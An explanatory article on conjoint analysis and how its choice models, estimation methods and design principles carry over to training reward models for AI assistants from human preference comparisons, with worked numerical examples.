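# What Conjoint Analysis Teaches About Learning Values from Comparisons

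## What is conjoint analysis, and how does it resemble training a reward model?

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods for working out how much people value each feature of something that has several features at once, such as a car with its price, its number of doors and its country of origin. Researchers show people whole options, ask them to rate, rank or choose, and infer from the answers what each feature contributed. Market researchers have used it since about 1970. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, call it by far the most used method in marketing research for analysing consumer trade-offs. (Paul Green did much to bring the method into marketing, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but the surveys of commercial practice that he and his co-authors cite point the same way.)

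Developers of AI assistants have a similar problem. They want answers that people find good, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people which of two answers is better. They use many such judgements to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. The formula that links scores to judgements is the one conjoint analysts fit to choices between products. Conjoint researchers have had decades to check their estimates against what people later did, and their results bear on how much to trust values learned from comparisons.

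### Attributes, levels, profiles and part-worths

Suppose a company wants to know what people value in an assistant's answers, and it looks at three features: whether an answer cites sources, whether it is long or short, and whether its tone is warm or plain. Each feature is an *attribute*, and each value an attribute can take is a *level*. The attribute "sources" has the levels cited and uncited. A *profile* is a complete option with one level for every attribute, such as a cited, short, plain answer. These three attributes, with two levels each, make eight possible profiles.

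A *part-worth* is the estimated contribution of one level to a profile's utility, which is a number for how much a person wants the whole profile. Suppose a study of one person estimates part-worths of 1.0 for cited sources, 0.6 for a short answer and 0.3 for a warm tone. The lowest level of each attribute (uncited, long and plain) is set to zero, which is a common convention. All the part-worths share one unit, so the analyst can add them up. A cited, short, warm answer has a utility of 1.9. A cited, long, plain one has 1.0, and an uncited, short, warm one has 0.9, so this person slightly prefers sources to brevity and warmth combined.

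Adding up part-worths assumes that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. A warm tone might please in a short answer but grate in a long one, in which case no single part-worth for warmth is right. Orme (2010), in *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis*, counts simple additivity among the method's "heroic assumptions" but maintains that it tends to work well in practice. Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint programs, distributes that history, so the claim needs support from the evidence in later sections.

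The company learns more by having people choose between profiles than by asking them how important sources, length and tone are. A person asked directly can call all three very important, and the company still does not know whether to use an answer's limited space for citations or for kindness. A choice between two profiles forces the person to give something up. It also fixes the range, which the direct question leaves vague. How much length matters depends on whether "long" means 300 words or 3,000, just as the importance of a credit card's annual fee depends on whether the fee runs up to $10 or up to $100.

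Orme makes the stronger claim that conjoint analysis rests on the premise that people cannot reliably say how they weight separate features, though analysts can infer the weights from their reactions to whole products. In practice, researchers have been less strict about this. Green and colleagues describe hybrid methods in which respondents first rate levels and attributes directly and then evaluate a few full profiles. The direct ratings mostly determine the order of the levels within an attribute, and the profiles mainly correct the weights between attributes. So people seem able to say that they prefer cited answers to uncited ones, but it takes a comparison to find out how much brevity they would give up for citations.

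Real studies are larger than the example. Green and colleagues describe a credit card study with 12 attributes and 35 levels in all, which allow 186,624 different cards. The researchers picked 64 profiles, enough to estimate each level's separate effect, and each respondent considered only eight of them.

### How the method developed

The name "conjoint analysis" comes from mathematical psychology. Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end, and on an older view, measurement required this kind of physical addition. Preferences can't be added this way, but in 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that an ordering can take the place of physical addition. Their abstract, which *Fundamental Measurement* quotes, concerns responses to pairs formed from two kinds of quantity, such as how well an answer is sourced and how long it is. If the ordering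 of these pairs satisfies certain axioms, both attributes can be measured on an interval scale, which, like Celsius, has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. One axiom requires that if cited answers rank above uncited ones when both are short, they also do so when both are long. However, the axioms don't allow for error, which is common in survey answers.

Green, then at the Wharton School, saw a use for this in marketing. With Vithala Rao, he wrote a working paper in 1969 and the field's first marketing journal article in 1971. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that the two had already been drawing maps of how consumers perceive competing products. Such maps were better at diagnosis than at prediction, because an engineer can't tell from a brand's position on a map which part to change. Conjoint analysis starts from levels the researcher has chosen, so its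 results refer to things a firm can change.

Early respondents sorted a deck of perhaps eighteen cards, each describing one profile, from best to worst. Researchers soon found that they got better data with *rating-based conjoint*, in which they asked respondents to score each card and ran an ordinary regression on the scores.

*Choice-based conjoint*, in which people pick one profile from a set, has a different origin. In 1965 a graduate student at Berkeley asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help analyzing data on where California's highway department had put its freeways, according to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*. Economists had no good tools for all-or-nothing decisions like the choice of a freeway route. McFadden finished a solution in 1968, and in an account for Access Magazine he credited earlier ideas of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. The paper that made the method famous, McFadden's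 *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), began as a working paper and came out in a book in 1974.

McFadden was interested in real decisions, such as how people travel to work. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined his model with the conjoint analysts' practice of designing the options that respondents choose between, and the result is also called a discrete choice experiment. Orme considers choices more realistic for respondents than ratings and easier to defend in theory. But choices are an inefficient way to collect preferences, because a respondent has to read several profiles and then reveals only which one they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. For about a decade, this usually left too little information to estimate one person's part-worths, so analysts pooled everyone's choices into one model.

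In 1985 two firms released conjoint programs for the personal computer. Bretton-Clark's program used full profiles. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, from Richard Johnson's company Sawtooth Software, chose each new trade-off based on the respondent's earlier answers. Orme reports that critics compared putting such tools in everyone's hands to "giving dynamite to babies". Both programs included a *market simulator*, which adds up each respondent's part-worths for every product on offer, treats the product with the highest total as that respondent's choice, and calculates the share of the sample each product would win. A manager could change a feature and rerun the simulator to see how the shares changed.

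*Hierarchical Bayes*, an estimation method that came into use in the 1990s, estimates part-worths for each person and uses the distribution across the sample to fill in what that person's own answers leave uncertain. The less information someone's choices provide, the more the method pulls their estimates towards the rest of the sample, so someone whose choices are consistent and unusual keeps unusual estimates. Helped by this method and by commercial software for choice studies, available from 1993, choice-based conjoint had overtaken rating-based methods by the turn of the century.

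### The random utility model

Some people will change their choice when offered the same pair of answers twice. A *random utility model* allows for this by assuming that each option's utility is a systematic part (here, the sum of its part-worths) plus a random term, and that a person chooses the option with the highest total.

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts two interpretations of the random term. Psychologists in the line of Thurstone and Luce saw choice as inherently probabilistic. McFadden took each individual's choice to be deterministic and attributed the randomness to differences between people that the data don't record. Both interpretations give the same equations, but the difference matters to a company deciding whether to build one assistant or two. If a sample splits 60 to 40 on a pair of answers,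 everyone may be mildly undecided under the psychologists' interpretation, while under McFadden's, 60 percent may firmly want one answer and 40 percent firmly want the other.

To get numbers out of the model, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the random terms. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is the *logit model*. Option A wins whenever B's random term exceeds A's by less than A's lead in systematic utility. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic curve, so with two options

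P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

where uA and uB are the systematic utilities. Equal utilities give 50 percent. In the running example, a cited, long, plain answer (1.0) against an uncited, short, plain one (0.6) gives a lead of 0.4 and a probability of 60 percent. The best profile against the worst, a lead of 1.9, gives 87 percent. Statisticians know the two-option case as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952 on paired comparisons.

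Only the difference between utilities enters the formula. Adding 5 to every profile's utility leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the convention of setting one level to zero loses nothing. A level that both profiles share also drops out, so a choice between two plain answers carries no information about tone.

The size of the utilities reflects both what a person values and how consistently they act on it. If every part-worth in the example doubles, the lead of 0.4 becomes 0.8 and the 60 percent becomes 69. The person's priorities stay the same, since sources still count for 1.0/0.6 times as much as brevity, but the person acts on them more consistently. The size of estimated utilities relative to the noise in choices is called *scale*. As noise vanishes, scale grows without limit and the model describes the textbook consumer, who always takes the better option. For this reason, in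 the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo advises normalising utilities before comparing them across datasets.

### What a reward model is and what it is for

A *reward model* is trained on people's judgements of AI outputs so that it can score new outputs. These people, called *annotators*, typically see a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. Some developers ask for finer grades, from "much better" to "slightly better", but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that in practice almost everyone reduces the grades to a chosen and a rejected response before training. Lambert's reason for collecting comparisons is that people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Conjoint analysts give a similar reason, that people can pick a product without being able to state their weights.

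Developers often build the reward model from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, replacing its final output layer with a component that returns a single number, the reward (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The reward corresponds to systematic utility, and the two-option logit formula turns the rewards of two responses into a probability that an annotator prefers the first.

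*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the fitting procedure. For each comparison, the model scores both responses, and the formula converts the scores into a probability for the choice the annotator made. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the model scores the cited answer 0.4 above the uncited one, the penalty is 0.51 if the annotator chose the cited answer and 0.91 if the annotator chose the uncited one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average penalty over all comparisons as small as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the preference model as a binary logit and the fitting as maximum likelihood for a choice model.

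The two methods are therefore more than analogous. If a developer restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features (whether a response cites sources, is short, and is warm), the fitted weights would be the part-worths of a choice-based conjoint study that pools all its respondents. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, and Zeng and colleagues note that a unique solution requires fixing the reward of some reference response, just as a conjoint analyst sets one level of each attribute to zero.

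Developers use the scores to train the *policy*, the model that writes the responses. Christiano and colleagues developed an early version of the whole procedure in 2017 for agents in simulated environments. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) summarises it as a loop: collect comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, fit the reward model, train the policy on the learned reward, and start again. For language models, the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective also includes a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before this stage.

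In the ideal solution that Zeng and colleagues give to this problem, the trained policy produces each response with a probability proportional to the reference model's probability for it times exp(reward/β). If the reference model writes two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.4, then with β at 1 the trained policy favours the higher-reward answer by 60 to 40, the same split as among the annotators. With β at 0.1, it favours that answer by 98 to 2. The assistant may therefore almost always give an answer that only a mild majority of annotators preferred. The strength of this effect depends on β and on the scale of the rewards, since doubling the rewards does the same as halving β.

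Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, keeps the two-option formula but trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It replaces each response's reward with β times the difference between the response's log-probability under the policy and its log-probability under the reference model.

### What corresponds to what

| Conjoint analysis | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Annotator |
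| Profile, made of attribute levels | Response to a prompt |
| Part-worths, added into a utility | Learned reward |
| Market simulator | Policy training |

Koyejo's slides explicitly equate the utility of choice models with the reward of reinforcement learning. The last row of the table is the loosest match, because a plain simulator only predicts how a given set of products would fare. Orme describes a later addition that is closer to policy training, in which automated search routines look through millions of possible product configurations for the best one. Both the product search and policy training try to maximize the fitted utilities, but the search is limited to levels that the researcher listed in advance, while a policy can write any text.

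Researchers in both fields need to test how well a fitted model predicts choices. A *holdout task* is a choice that the researcher keeps out of the fitting and uses for this test. The *hit rate* is the share of holdout choices that the model predicts correctly; with two options, guessing gets half of them right. Developers of reward models call the same quantity accuracy. Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy", because developers fit the reward model to classify preferences but want a better policy. Conjoint analysts have a similar worry, since a model can predict the holdout choices in a survey well and still be wrong about what the respondents buy.

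## How are ratings, rankings and choices turned into utilities?

The logit formula turns part-worths into the probability of a choice. Analysts have to work backwards from people's answers to part-worths, and the method depends on whether people rated the options, ranked them or chose one. The example for all three methods is an invented respondent who likes cited sources (a part-worth of 1.0), long answers (0.5) and a warm tone (0.2). Unlike the person in the earlier example, this one prefers long answers to short ones, so the levels with part-worths of zero are uncited, short and plain.

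### Ratings

In the rating studies that Green and colleagues describe, respondents sort cards into a few ordered piles and then score each card from 0 to 100 for how likely they would be to buy what it describes. Suppose the respondent scores four answers on a similar scale:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Cited, long, warm | 95 |
| Cited, short, plain | 60 |
| Uncited, long, plain | 35 |
| Uncited, short, warm | 20 |

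For each answer the analyst records a 1 or a 0 for whether it is cited, whether it is long and whether it is warm. These are *indicator variables*, or dummy variables. Ordinary least-squares regression then finds the four numbers (a, b₁, b₂ and b₃) that bring the following sum as close as possible to the scores:

score = a + b₁ × cited + b₂ × long + b₃ × warm

The four answers are balanced: one of the two cited answers is long and one is warm, and the same is true of the uncited pair. Each coefficient is therefore the difference between two averages. The cited answers average 77.5 and the uncited ones 27.5, so citations are worth 50 points. The same calculation gives 25 points for length and 10 for warmth. The intercept a is 10, which is the predicted score for an uncited, short, plain answer, a combination the respondent never saw.

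These part-worths are in the same proportions as 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, but they are measured in points on the rating scale. With only four scores for four unknowns, there is also no data left to estimate the error. Real studies use more cards, usually 16 to 32 for six or seven attributes, according to Green and colleagues.

### Why regression on ratings displaced the ordinal methods

The first conjoint programs used rankings rather than scores. Monanova, designed by the statistician Joseph Kruskal in 1965, searches for part-worths whose sums reproduce the respondent's ordering of the profiles as closely as possible. It can stretch or shrink the distances between ranks in any way that keeps the order. Linmap, a later program by Shocker and Srinivasan, compares profiles in pairs and uses linear programming to minimise the total amount by which the part-worths contradict the ranking.

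An ordering can contain surprisingly little information about the size of part-worths. Anyone for whom citations outweigh length and warmth together, and length outweighs warmth, would rank all eight possible answers exactly as the respondent above would, with the four cited ones on top. A part-worth of 10 for citations fits this ranking as well as a part-worth of 1.0. Luce and Tukey's theorem gets an interval scale from an ordering, but only for attributes that vary finely enough for a little more of one to make up for a little less of the other, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no features.

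Green and colleagues recall that users of Monanova and Linmap soon found regression on ratings to be a robust alternative, citing comparisons from 1976 and 1978. Regression also needed no special program and provided standard errors. At about the same time, designs that select a small, balanced set of profiles reduced the number of cards each respondent had to judge. The use of regression with these designs spread quickly from the mid-1970s.

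In exchange, analysts had to assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Regression treats the move from 20 to 30 as the same gain in utility as the move from 80 to 90, but respondents may not use the scale that way. In 2005, Harrison, Gillespie and Fields tested this assumption in *Analysis of Cardinal and Ordinal Assumptions in Conjoint Analysis*, using three sets of ratings, each on a scale of about ten points. The ratings came from 111 consumers judging crawfish nuggets, 133 retailers judging ostrich meat and 144 consumers judging crawfish sausage. They fitted an ordered probit, a model that doesn't require equal steps because it estimates where on the utility scale each rating ends and the next begins.

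The steps were unequal in all three. Among the ostrich retailers, a rating of 8 covered about four times as much of the utility scale as a 7 or a 9. Yet Harrison and colleagues found almost the same part-worths with a tobit model, which assumes equal steps and allows for people who would have gone past the ends of the scale. The standardised effect of price on the nuggets, for example, was −1.815 in the model with unequal steps and −1.805 in the tobit.

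So the assumption was false but did almost no harm. One likely reason is that in a balanced design every attribute moves scores across much the same part of the scale, so an 8 that covers too wide a range distorts all the averages in the same way. But a linear model will probably work badly if people can use ten ratings and give almost everything a 9 or a 10, according to a passage from the textbook *Regression and Other Stories* that one of its authors quotes under the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026). People also use scales differently from one another. The intercept absorbs a habit of scoring everything high, as the textbook chapter *Preference Measurement* points out, but a habit of staying between 40 and 60 still shrinks all of a respondent's part-worths, however strongly that person feels.

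Developers of reward models can collect scores too. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists them among the forms of human feedback, though it describes pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of feedback from AI judges, provides scores that can be combined with pairwise comparisons. Its developers trained a reward model on pairs, but used the difference between the two answers' scores as the margin by which the better answer should win. Like conjoint analysts, they had a problem with scales, because the datasets they combined were scored differently. They had to fit all the margins into the range from 0 to 1 to keep the training stable.

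### Choices

Analysts estimate part-worths from choices by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the part-worths that would make people's actual choices most probable. They can't use ordinary regression because a choice contains no number to regress.

Suppose the respondent, or a group of people with the same tastes, makes 300 choices between answers that differ in a single feature. A cited answer beats an uncited one in 73 choices out of 100, a long one beats a short one in 62 out of 100, and a warm one beats a plain one in 55 out of 100. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probabilities equal these shares. Under the logit formula, that happens when each part-worth is the logarithm of the odds, so citations get ln(73/27) = 0.99, length gets ln(62/38) = 0.49 and warmth gets ln(55/45) = 0.20. These estimates match the part-worths of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 to within rounding error, even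 though nobody scored any answers, because how often people choose one option over another reflects how much they prefer it.

The fitted part-worths also give predictions for pairs that nobody judged. A cited, short, plain answer has a utility of 1.0 and an uncited, long, warm one has 0.7. The lead is 0.3, and

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.574

If the study had also included this pair, there would be four shares to match and only three part-worths, and in general no set of part-worths would match every share exactly. The maximum-likelihood estimates would match totals instead. Over all the pairs in which only one answer is cited, the model would predict exactly as many wins for the cited answer as people gave it, and the same would hold for length and warmth.

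The method fails when people are too consistent. If the cited answer had won all 100 times, the odds would be infinite, and the estimated part-worth would keep rising for as long as the computer ran. A single person who makes a dozen choices may well take the cited answer every time. Partly for this reason, analysts pooled everyone's choices before hierarchical Bayes came into use.

### Rankings as a run of choices

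Once analysts had a formula for choices, they could also apply it to rankings. They treat a ranking of three answers as two choices, in which the respondent first picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. Punj and Staelin used this method in 1978 to study how people choose business schools, and Beggs, Cardell and Hausman used it in 1981 to estimate the demand for electric cars. Marketing researchers call this model the exploded logit, economists call it the rank-ordered logit, and statisticians call it the Plackett–Luce model, according to the manual page for Stata's *cmrologit* command, which fits it.

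We can add a third answer to the two from the last example, an uncited, short, plain one with a utility of 0. Each answer gets a strength, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does when it presents the Bradley–Terry model. The strength is the exponential of the utility, so the three strengths are 2.72, 2.01 and 1. An answer's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total of all three.

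- The cited, short, plain answer comes first with probability 2.72 / 5.73 = 0.474.
- The uncited, long, warm answer then beats the uncited, short, plain one with probability 2.01 / 3.01 = 0.668.
- The whole ranking has probability 0.474 × 0.668 = 0.317.

A person who shuffled the three answers at random would produce this order one time in six, or 0.167.

The two probabilities can be multiplied, but this needs proof, because someone whose random terms favoured the first answer might have unusual random terms for the others too. The derivation in *Survey Statistics* amounts to treating the ranking as a race. If utilities have Gumbel noise, then exp(−utility) behaves like a waiting time with no memory, such as the time until a radioactive atom decays, and the option with the highest utility has the shortest wait. When the first option has finished, the remaining ones are as likely to finish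 in any given order as if the race had just begun. The pairwise formula also still holds. Three of the six possible orders put the cited, short, plain answer above the long, warm one, and their probabilities (0.317, 0.157 and 0.100) add up to the same 0.574 as before.

Rankings give more information per profile read than first choices alone. In Stata's example, personnel managers in the Netherlands ranked fictitious job applicants. From eight rankings for research posts, the estimated weight of good grades is 1.87, with a standard error of 0.45. If the analyst keeps only each manager's first choice, the estimate is 1.51 and the standard error is 1.11, about two and a half times as large.

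Weights estimated from the lower places in a ranking tend to be smaller than those from the top. Researchers have usually attributed this to people growing careless as they rank. *An Application of a Rank Ordered Probit Modeling Approach* (Nair, Astroza and colleagues, 2017) cites work by Yan and Yoo in which the shrinkage also arises from the way the model splits a ranking into separate choices.

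The other difficulty is that the logit gives different results depending on whether people rank from best to worst or from worst to best. Suppose the respondent first throws out the worst answer and then the worse of the other two, with the same logit formula applied to how bad each answer is. The same final order now has probability 0.308 instead of 0.317. That gap is small, but reversing the managers' rankings in Stata changes the weight of good grades from 1.98 to −1.21, not the expected −1.98. Nair and colleagues trace the incompatibility to a 1965 theorem of Luce and Suppes.

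Rankings are common in reward modelling too. Annotators may order several responses to a prompt, and *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes losses for full and partial rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, instead broke each ranking into all its pairs. In the example, that makes three comparisons, whose probabilities multiply to 0.281. This is lower than the ranking's true probability of 0.317 because the calculation treats overlapping pairs as separate evidence. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, which they attributed to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking.

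### What choices cannot reveal

An analyst cannot determine two things about the utilities from choices, however many are collected. The first is their level, because only differences between utilities enter the logit formula. A choice model therefore has no overall intercept, as SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* notes, whereas the ratings regression had one.

The zero point of a reward model is also arbitrary, and InstructGPT's developers shifted the rewards so that answers written by their labellers scored 0 on average. Reward models leave even more undetermined, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 5 from every response to another wouldn't change any predicted choice. If a poem gets a reward of 3 and a tax calculation gets 1, the comparisons give no reason to think the poem is the better response.

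The other thing out of reach is the size of utilities apart from the noise. To see why, write the size of the noise into the model. Option A has the utility uA + s × eA, where eA is a random draw from a standard Gumbel distribution and s is a multiplier for the noise, and B has the same with its own draw. A person picks A when

uA + s × eA > uB + s × eB

Rearrange and divide by s, and the condition becomes

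(uA − uB) / s > eB − eA

The right-hand side has a fixed distribution. All that the analyst can vary on the left is the ratio of the utility difference to s, so

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)/s))

Any two sets of part-worths and noise with the same ratio predict the same choices in every pair or ranking. If the respondent's part-worths are half as large (0.5, 0.25 and 0.1), the lead of 0.3 shrinks to 0.15 and the probability falls from 0.574 to 0.537. If the noise doubles instead, the lead relative to the noise is 0.3/2 = 0.15 and the probability is again 0.537. We therefore can't distinguish a respondent who cares less from one who is more erratic, however many of their choices we observe.

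Software arbitrarily fixes s at 1, which sets the variance of the noise at π²/6, and reports part-worths in that unit. Theoretical work on reward learning does something similar. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that choice probabilities determine the total reward of every sequence of events up to an added constant. The theorem assumes that the judge's noisiness is known. If it were unknown, the unit of reward would be undetermined too.

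This matters when comparing raw part-worths between groups. If citations have a part-worth of 1.0 in one group and 0.5 in another, the second group may care less about citations or may just answer less consistently. Stata's manual gives the same warning about comparing men with women. The problem also affects what an assistant learns, because annotators with the same values but noisier answers produce a reward model with smaller gaps between responses. If the developer leaves the penalty for drifting from the reference model unchanged, the trained policy then moves less towards the preferred answers.

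### Why ratios survive: willingness to pay

Dividing one part-worth by another removes the problem, because the noise has scaled both by the same factor. The ratio analysts use most is *willingness to pay*, the part-worth of a feature divided by the utility lost when the price rises by one dollar.

Suppose the study had also varied the assistant's monthly price, and each extra dollar lowered utility by 0.1. A citation habit worth 1.0 is then worth $10 a month to this respondent, length is worth $5 and warmth $2. Now let the noise double:

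| | Original noise | Doubled noise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated part-worth of cited sources | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Estimated effect of one more dollar | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Probability that the cited, short, plain answer beats the uncited, long, warm one | 0.574 | 0.537 |
| Willingness to pay for cited sources | $10 | $10 |

Transport researchers use the same method to estimate the monetary value of travellers' time, dividing the weight on minutes by the weight on cost. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer preferences from travel behaviour, adds that the result holds only if time and cost are not confounded with something the analyst left out. If the faster route is also safer, some of the apparent value of time is really the value of safety. A designed survey can avoid this by varying the attributes independently.

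Even in a well-designed survey, dividing a part-worth by the price effect gives a valid willingness to pay only if other conditions hold. *Preference Measurement* points out that each additional dollar must reduce utility by the same amount, which fails when the price approaches a person's budget limit. The part-worth and the price effect must also share the same noise, so dividing one study's citation part-worth by another study's price effect gives nothing meaningful. And if a respondent hardly reacts to price, the denominator is close to zero and the resulting willingness to pay can be absurdly large.

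When people are asked directly what they would pay, their answers may depend on irrelevant numbers. In experiments that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003, people first considered a price made from digits of their Social Security number. That price shifted what they offered, though they still offered more when they would get more. A 2012 replication attempt found a much weaker effect. *Preference Measurement* cites the dispute as support for inferring money values from trade-offs, but acknowledges that the prices in a conjoint study may also act as anchors. It recommends running versions with different price ranges to check that the price coefficient stays the same.

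A reward model usually has no price among its inputs, so developers can't express its scores in dollars. They can still compare gaps between rewards, because the ratio of two gaps doesn't depend on the constant added to every reward or on the amount of noise. In the example, the cited, short, plain answer scores 0.3 above the long, warm one and 1.0 above the uncited, short, plain one, so the first gap is three tenths of the second.

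### From part-worths to a neural network

When people choose between two profiles, the maximum-likelihood part-worths are those that minimise the average penalty

−(1/N) Σ log σ(w·x_chosen − w·x_rejected)

Here N is the number of choices, and x is a profile's list of ones and zeros. The dot stands for the weighted sum, in which each 1 brings in its part-worth from the list w, and σ(z) is short for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the two-option logit formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the loss for a reward model from the same starting point and arrives at

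−(1/N) Σ log σ(r(q, y_chosen) − r(q, y_rejected))

where q is the prompt, y is the text of a response and r is a neural network. The network has taken the place of the weighted sum, and everything else is as it was.

Conjoint models and reward models also learn from a comparison in the same way. In both, the size of the correction is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes out this factor for reward models. If the model gave an answer a probability of 0.574, the correction is 0.426 when that answer wins and 0.574 in the opposite direction when it loses. In the conjoint model, the correction changes three numbers, called citations, length and warmth. In a reward model, it changes between 350 million and 70 billion unnamed parameters, and it also changes the scores of answers that nobody compared.

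The network doesn't have to assume additivity, as a weighted sum does, and it can respond to features that no researcher thought to list, such as a misplaced joke. But with a weighted sum, the logit likelihood has a single peak, so two analysts with the same (sufficiently varied) data will find the same part-worths, whereas two training runs of a network can end with quite different parameters and similar scores. Each part-worth also comes with a standard error, for which a reward model has no ready equivalent.

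The greatest loss with a reward model is that one can no longer look up how much each attribute counts. In Stata's example, an analyst can investigate whether the managers discriminated by sex by reading the weight for female applicants. It is −0.46 with a standard error of 0.36, which is too uncertain to count as evidence either way. A reward model doesn't list a weight for each attribute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, by whether their probabilities match observed frequencies, and by how a system trained on them behaves. None of these measures shows directly whether citations raise the reward, or by how much.

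A developer can estimate something like a part-worth by taking a response, writing a second version that differs only in its citations, and comparing the two rewards. The difference holds only for that response to that prompt, but an average over many responses comes closer to what a conjoint study reports. Changing only the citations is hard, though. An analyst can change "uncited" to "cited" on a conjoint card and leave the rest alone, but adding sources to running text makes the answer longer and probably more formal, and the network's reward reflects all of these changes.

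## Which comparisons should people be asked to make?

Before estimating part-worths, an analyst has to decide which profiles to show. In the credit card study that Green and colleagues describe, the researchers used 64 of the 186,624 possible cards, and each person considered eight.

So few cards were enough because the researchers assumed that part-worths simply add up. Setting one level of each of the 12 attributes to zero leaves 23 part-worths for the 35 levels, plus an intercept, so the researchers had 24 unknowns to estimate from the 64 profiles. Eight scores are too few to estimate them for a single person, so the study also used direct ratings of levels and attributes.

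### What a fraction of the profiles can miss

A *full factorial* design uses every possible profile, and a *fractional factorial* design uses a carefully chosen subset. The four answers that the invented respondent rated in the last section are a small fractional factorial, made up of half the eight possible combinations. Their balance keeps the attributes uncorrelated.

The saving depends on the features having no *interactions*, meaning that the effect of one feature doesn't depend on another. The regression put warmth at 10 points from the respondent's scores of 95, 60, 35 and 20. Another respondent might not care about tone but think sources matter more in a long answer. This person gives 20 to any uncited, short answer and adds 40 for citations, 15 for length, and another 20 if the answer is both cited and long. The four scores are again 95, 60, 35 and 20, so the regression wrongly puts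 warmth at 10 points for this person too. A fifth card showing a cited, long, plain answer would have exposed the error, because the original respondent would give it 85 and this one would give it 95.

Allowing for every interaction between two attributes in the credit card study would add 235 unknowns, far more than 64 profiles could determine. Analysts therefore usually assume that most interactions are zero, or pick out a few they suspect are not and add profiles to estimate them.

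### Features that vary together

A design can also fail when additivity holds. Suppose every cited answer in a study is long and every uncited one is short. The respondent with part-worths of 1.0 for citations and 0.5 for length will choose the cited answer 82 percent of the time, because its lead is 1.5. But any two part-worths that add up to 1.5 predict the same 82 percent:

| Citations | Length | Cited, long over uncited, short | Cited, short over uncited, long |
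|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 82% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% |

More respondents wouldn't help, because the study never includes the comparison in the last column, the only one in the table that separates the three cases. A company that relied on this study couldn't tell whether to add sources or just write more.

Imperfect correlation between features is less serious, but it still increases the number of answers needed. In an ordinary regression on two features with a correlation of r, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, this factor is about 5.3, so the analyst needs about five times as many answers for the same precision.

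However, if price varies independently of the other features, respondents will see unrealistic products, such as luxurious ones at bargain prices and poor ones at high prices. Sawtooth Software's *The Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC) Technical Paper* (2014) describes a compromise. The program adds up a price for each feature and then randomly raises or lowers the total, for example by up to 30 percent. Better products then usually cost more, but the random variation still lets the analyst separate the effect of price from that of the features.

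### Measuring the efficiency of a design

Analysts compare designs by how precisely they would pin down the part-worths. For choices between two profiles in a logit model, they calculate the *information matrix*

M = Σ P(1 − P) d dᵀ

The sum runs over all the comparisons. P is the probability that a person picks the first profile, and d is the first profile's list of ones and zeros minus the second's. If citations and length are the only attributes, d is (1, 1) when a cited, long answer is compared with an uncited, short one, and (1, −1) when a cited, short answer is compared with an uncited, long one. d dᵀ is then a two-by-two table. Its diagonal shows how much the two profiles differ on each attribute, and the other two entries show whether the attributes differ in the same direction.

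The inverse of M gives the approximate variances of the estimates. A *D-efficient* design makes the determinant of M as large as possible, which, as Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser, in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, explain, minimises the volume of the region in which the true part-worths probably lie. Suppose the analyst knows nothing about the part-worths yet and sets every P to one half. Three ways of spending 100 comparisons then look like this:

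| Comparisons | Determinant | Standard error of each part-worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of cited, long against uncited, short | 0 | Not estimable |
| 50 that differ only in citations, 50 that differ only in length | 156 | 0.28 |
| 50 of cited, long against uncited, short; 50 of cited, short against uncited, long | 625 | 0.20 |

The zero in the top row comes from the confounding described earlier. The other two designs separate the features, but the bottom one needs half as many comparisons for the same precision, because every choice in it gives information about both part-worths.

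This is the usual argument against *overlap*, which means giving the profiles in a choice the same level of an attribute. Designers also want *level balance*, which means showing each level of an attribute equally often, so that no part-worth depends on just a few answers. This isn't always possible, as in the credit card study, where 64 cards couldn't show all six annual prices equally often.

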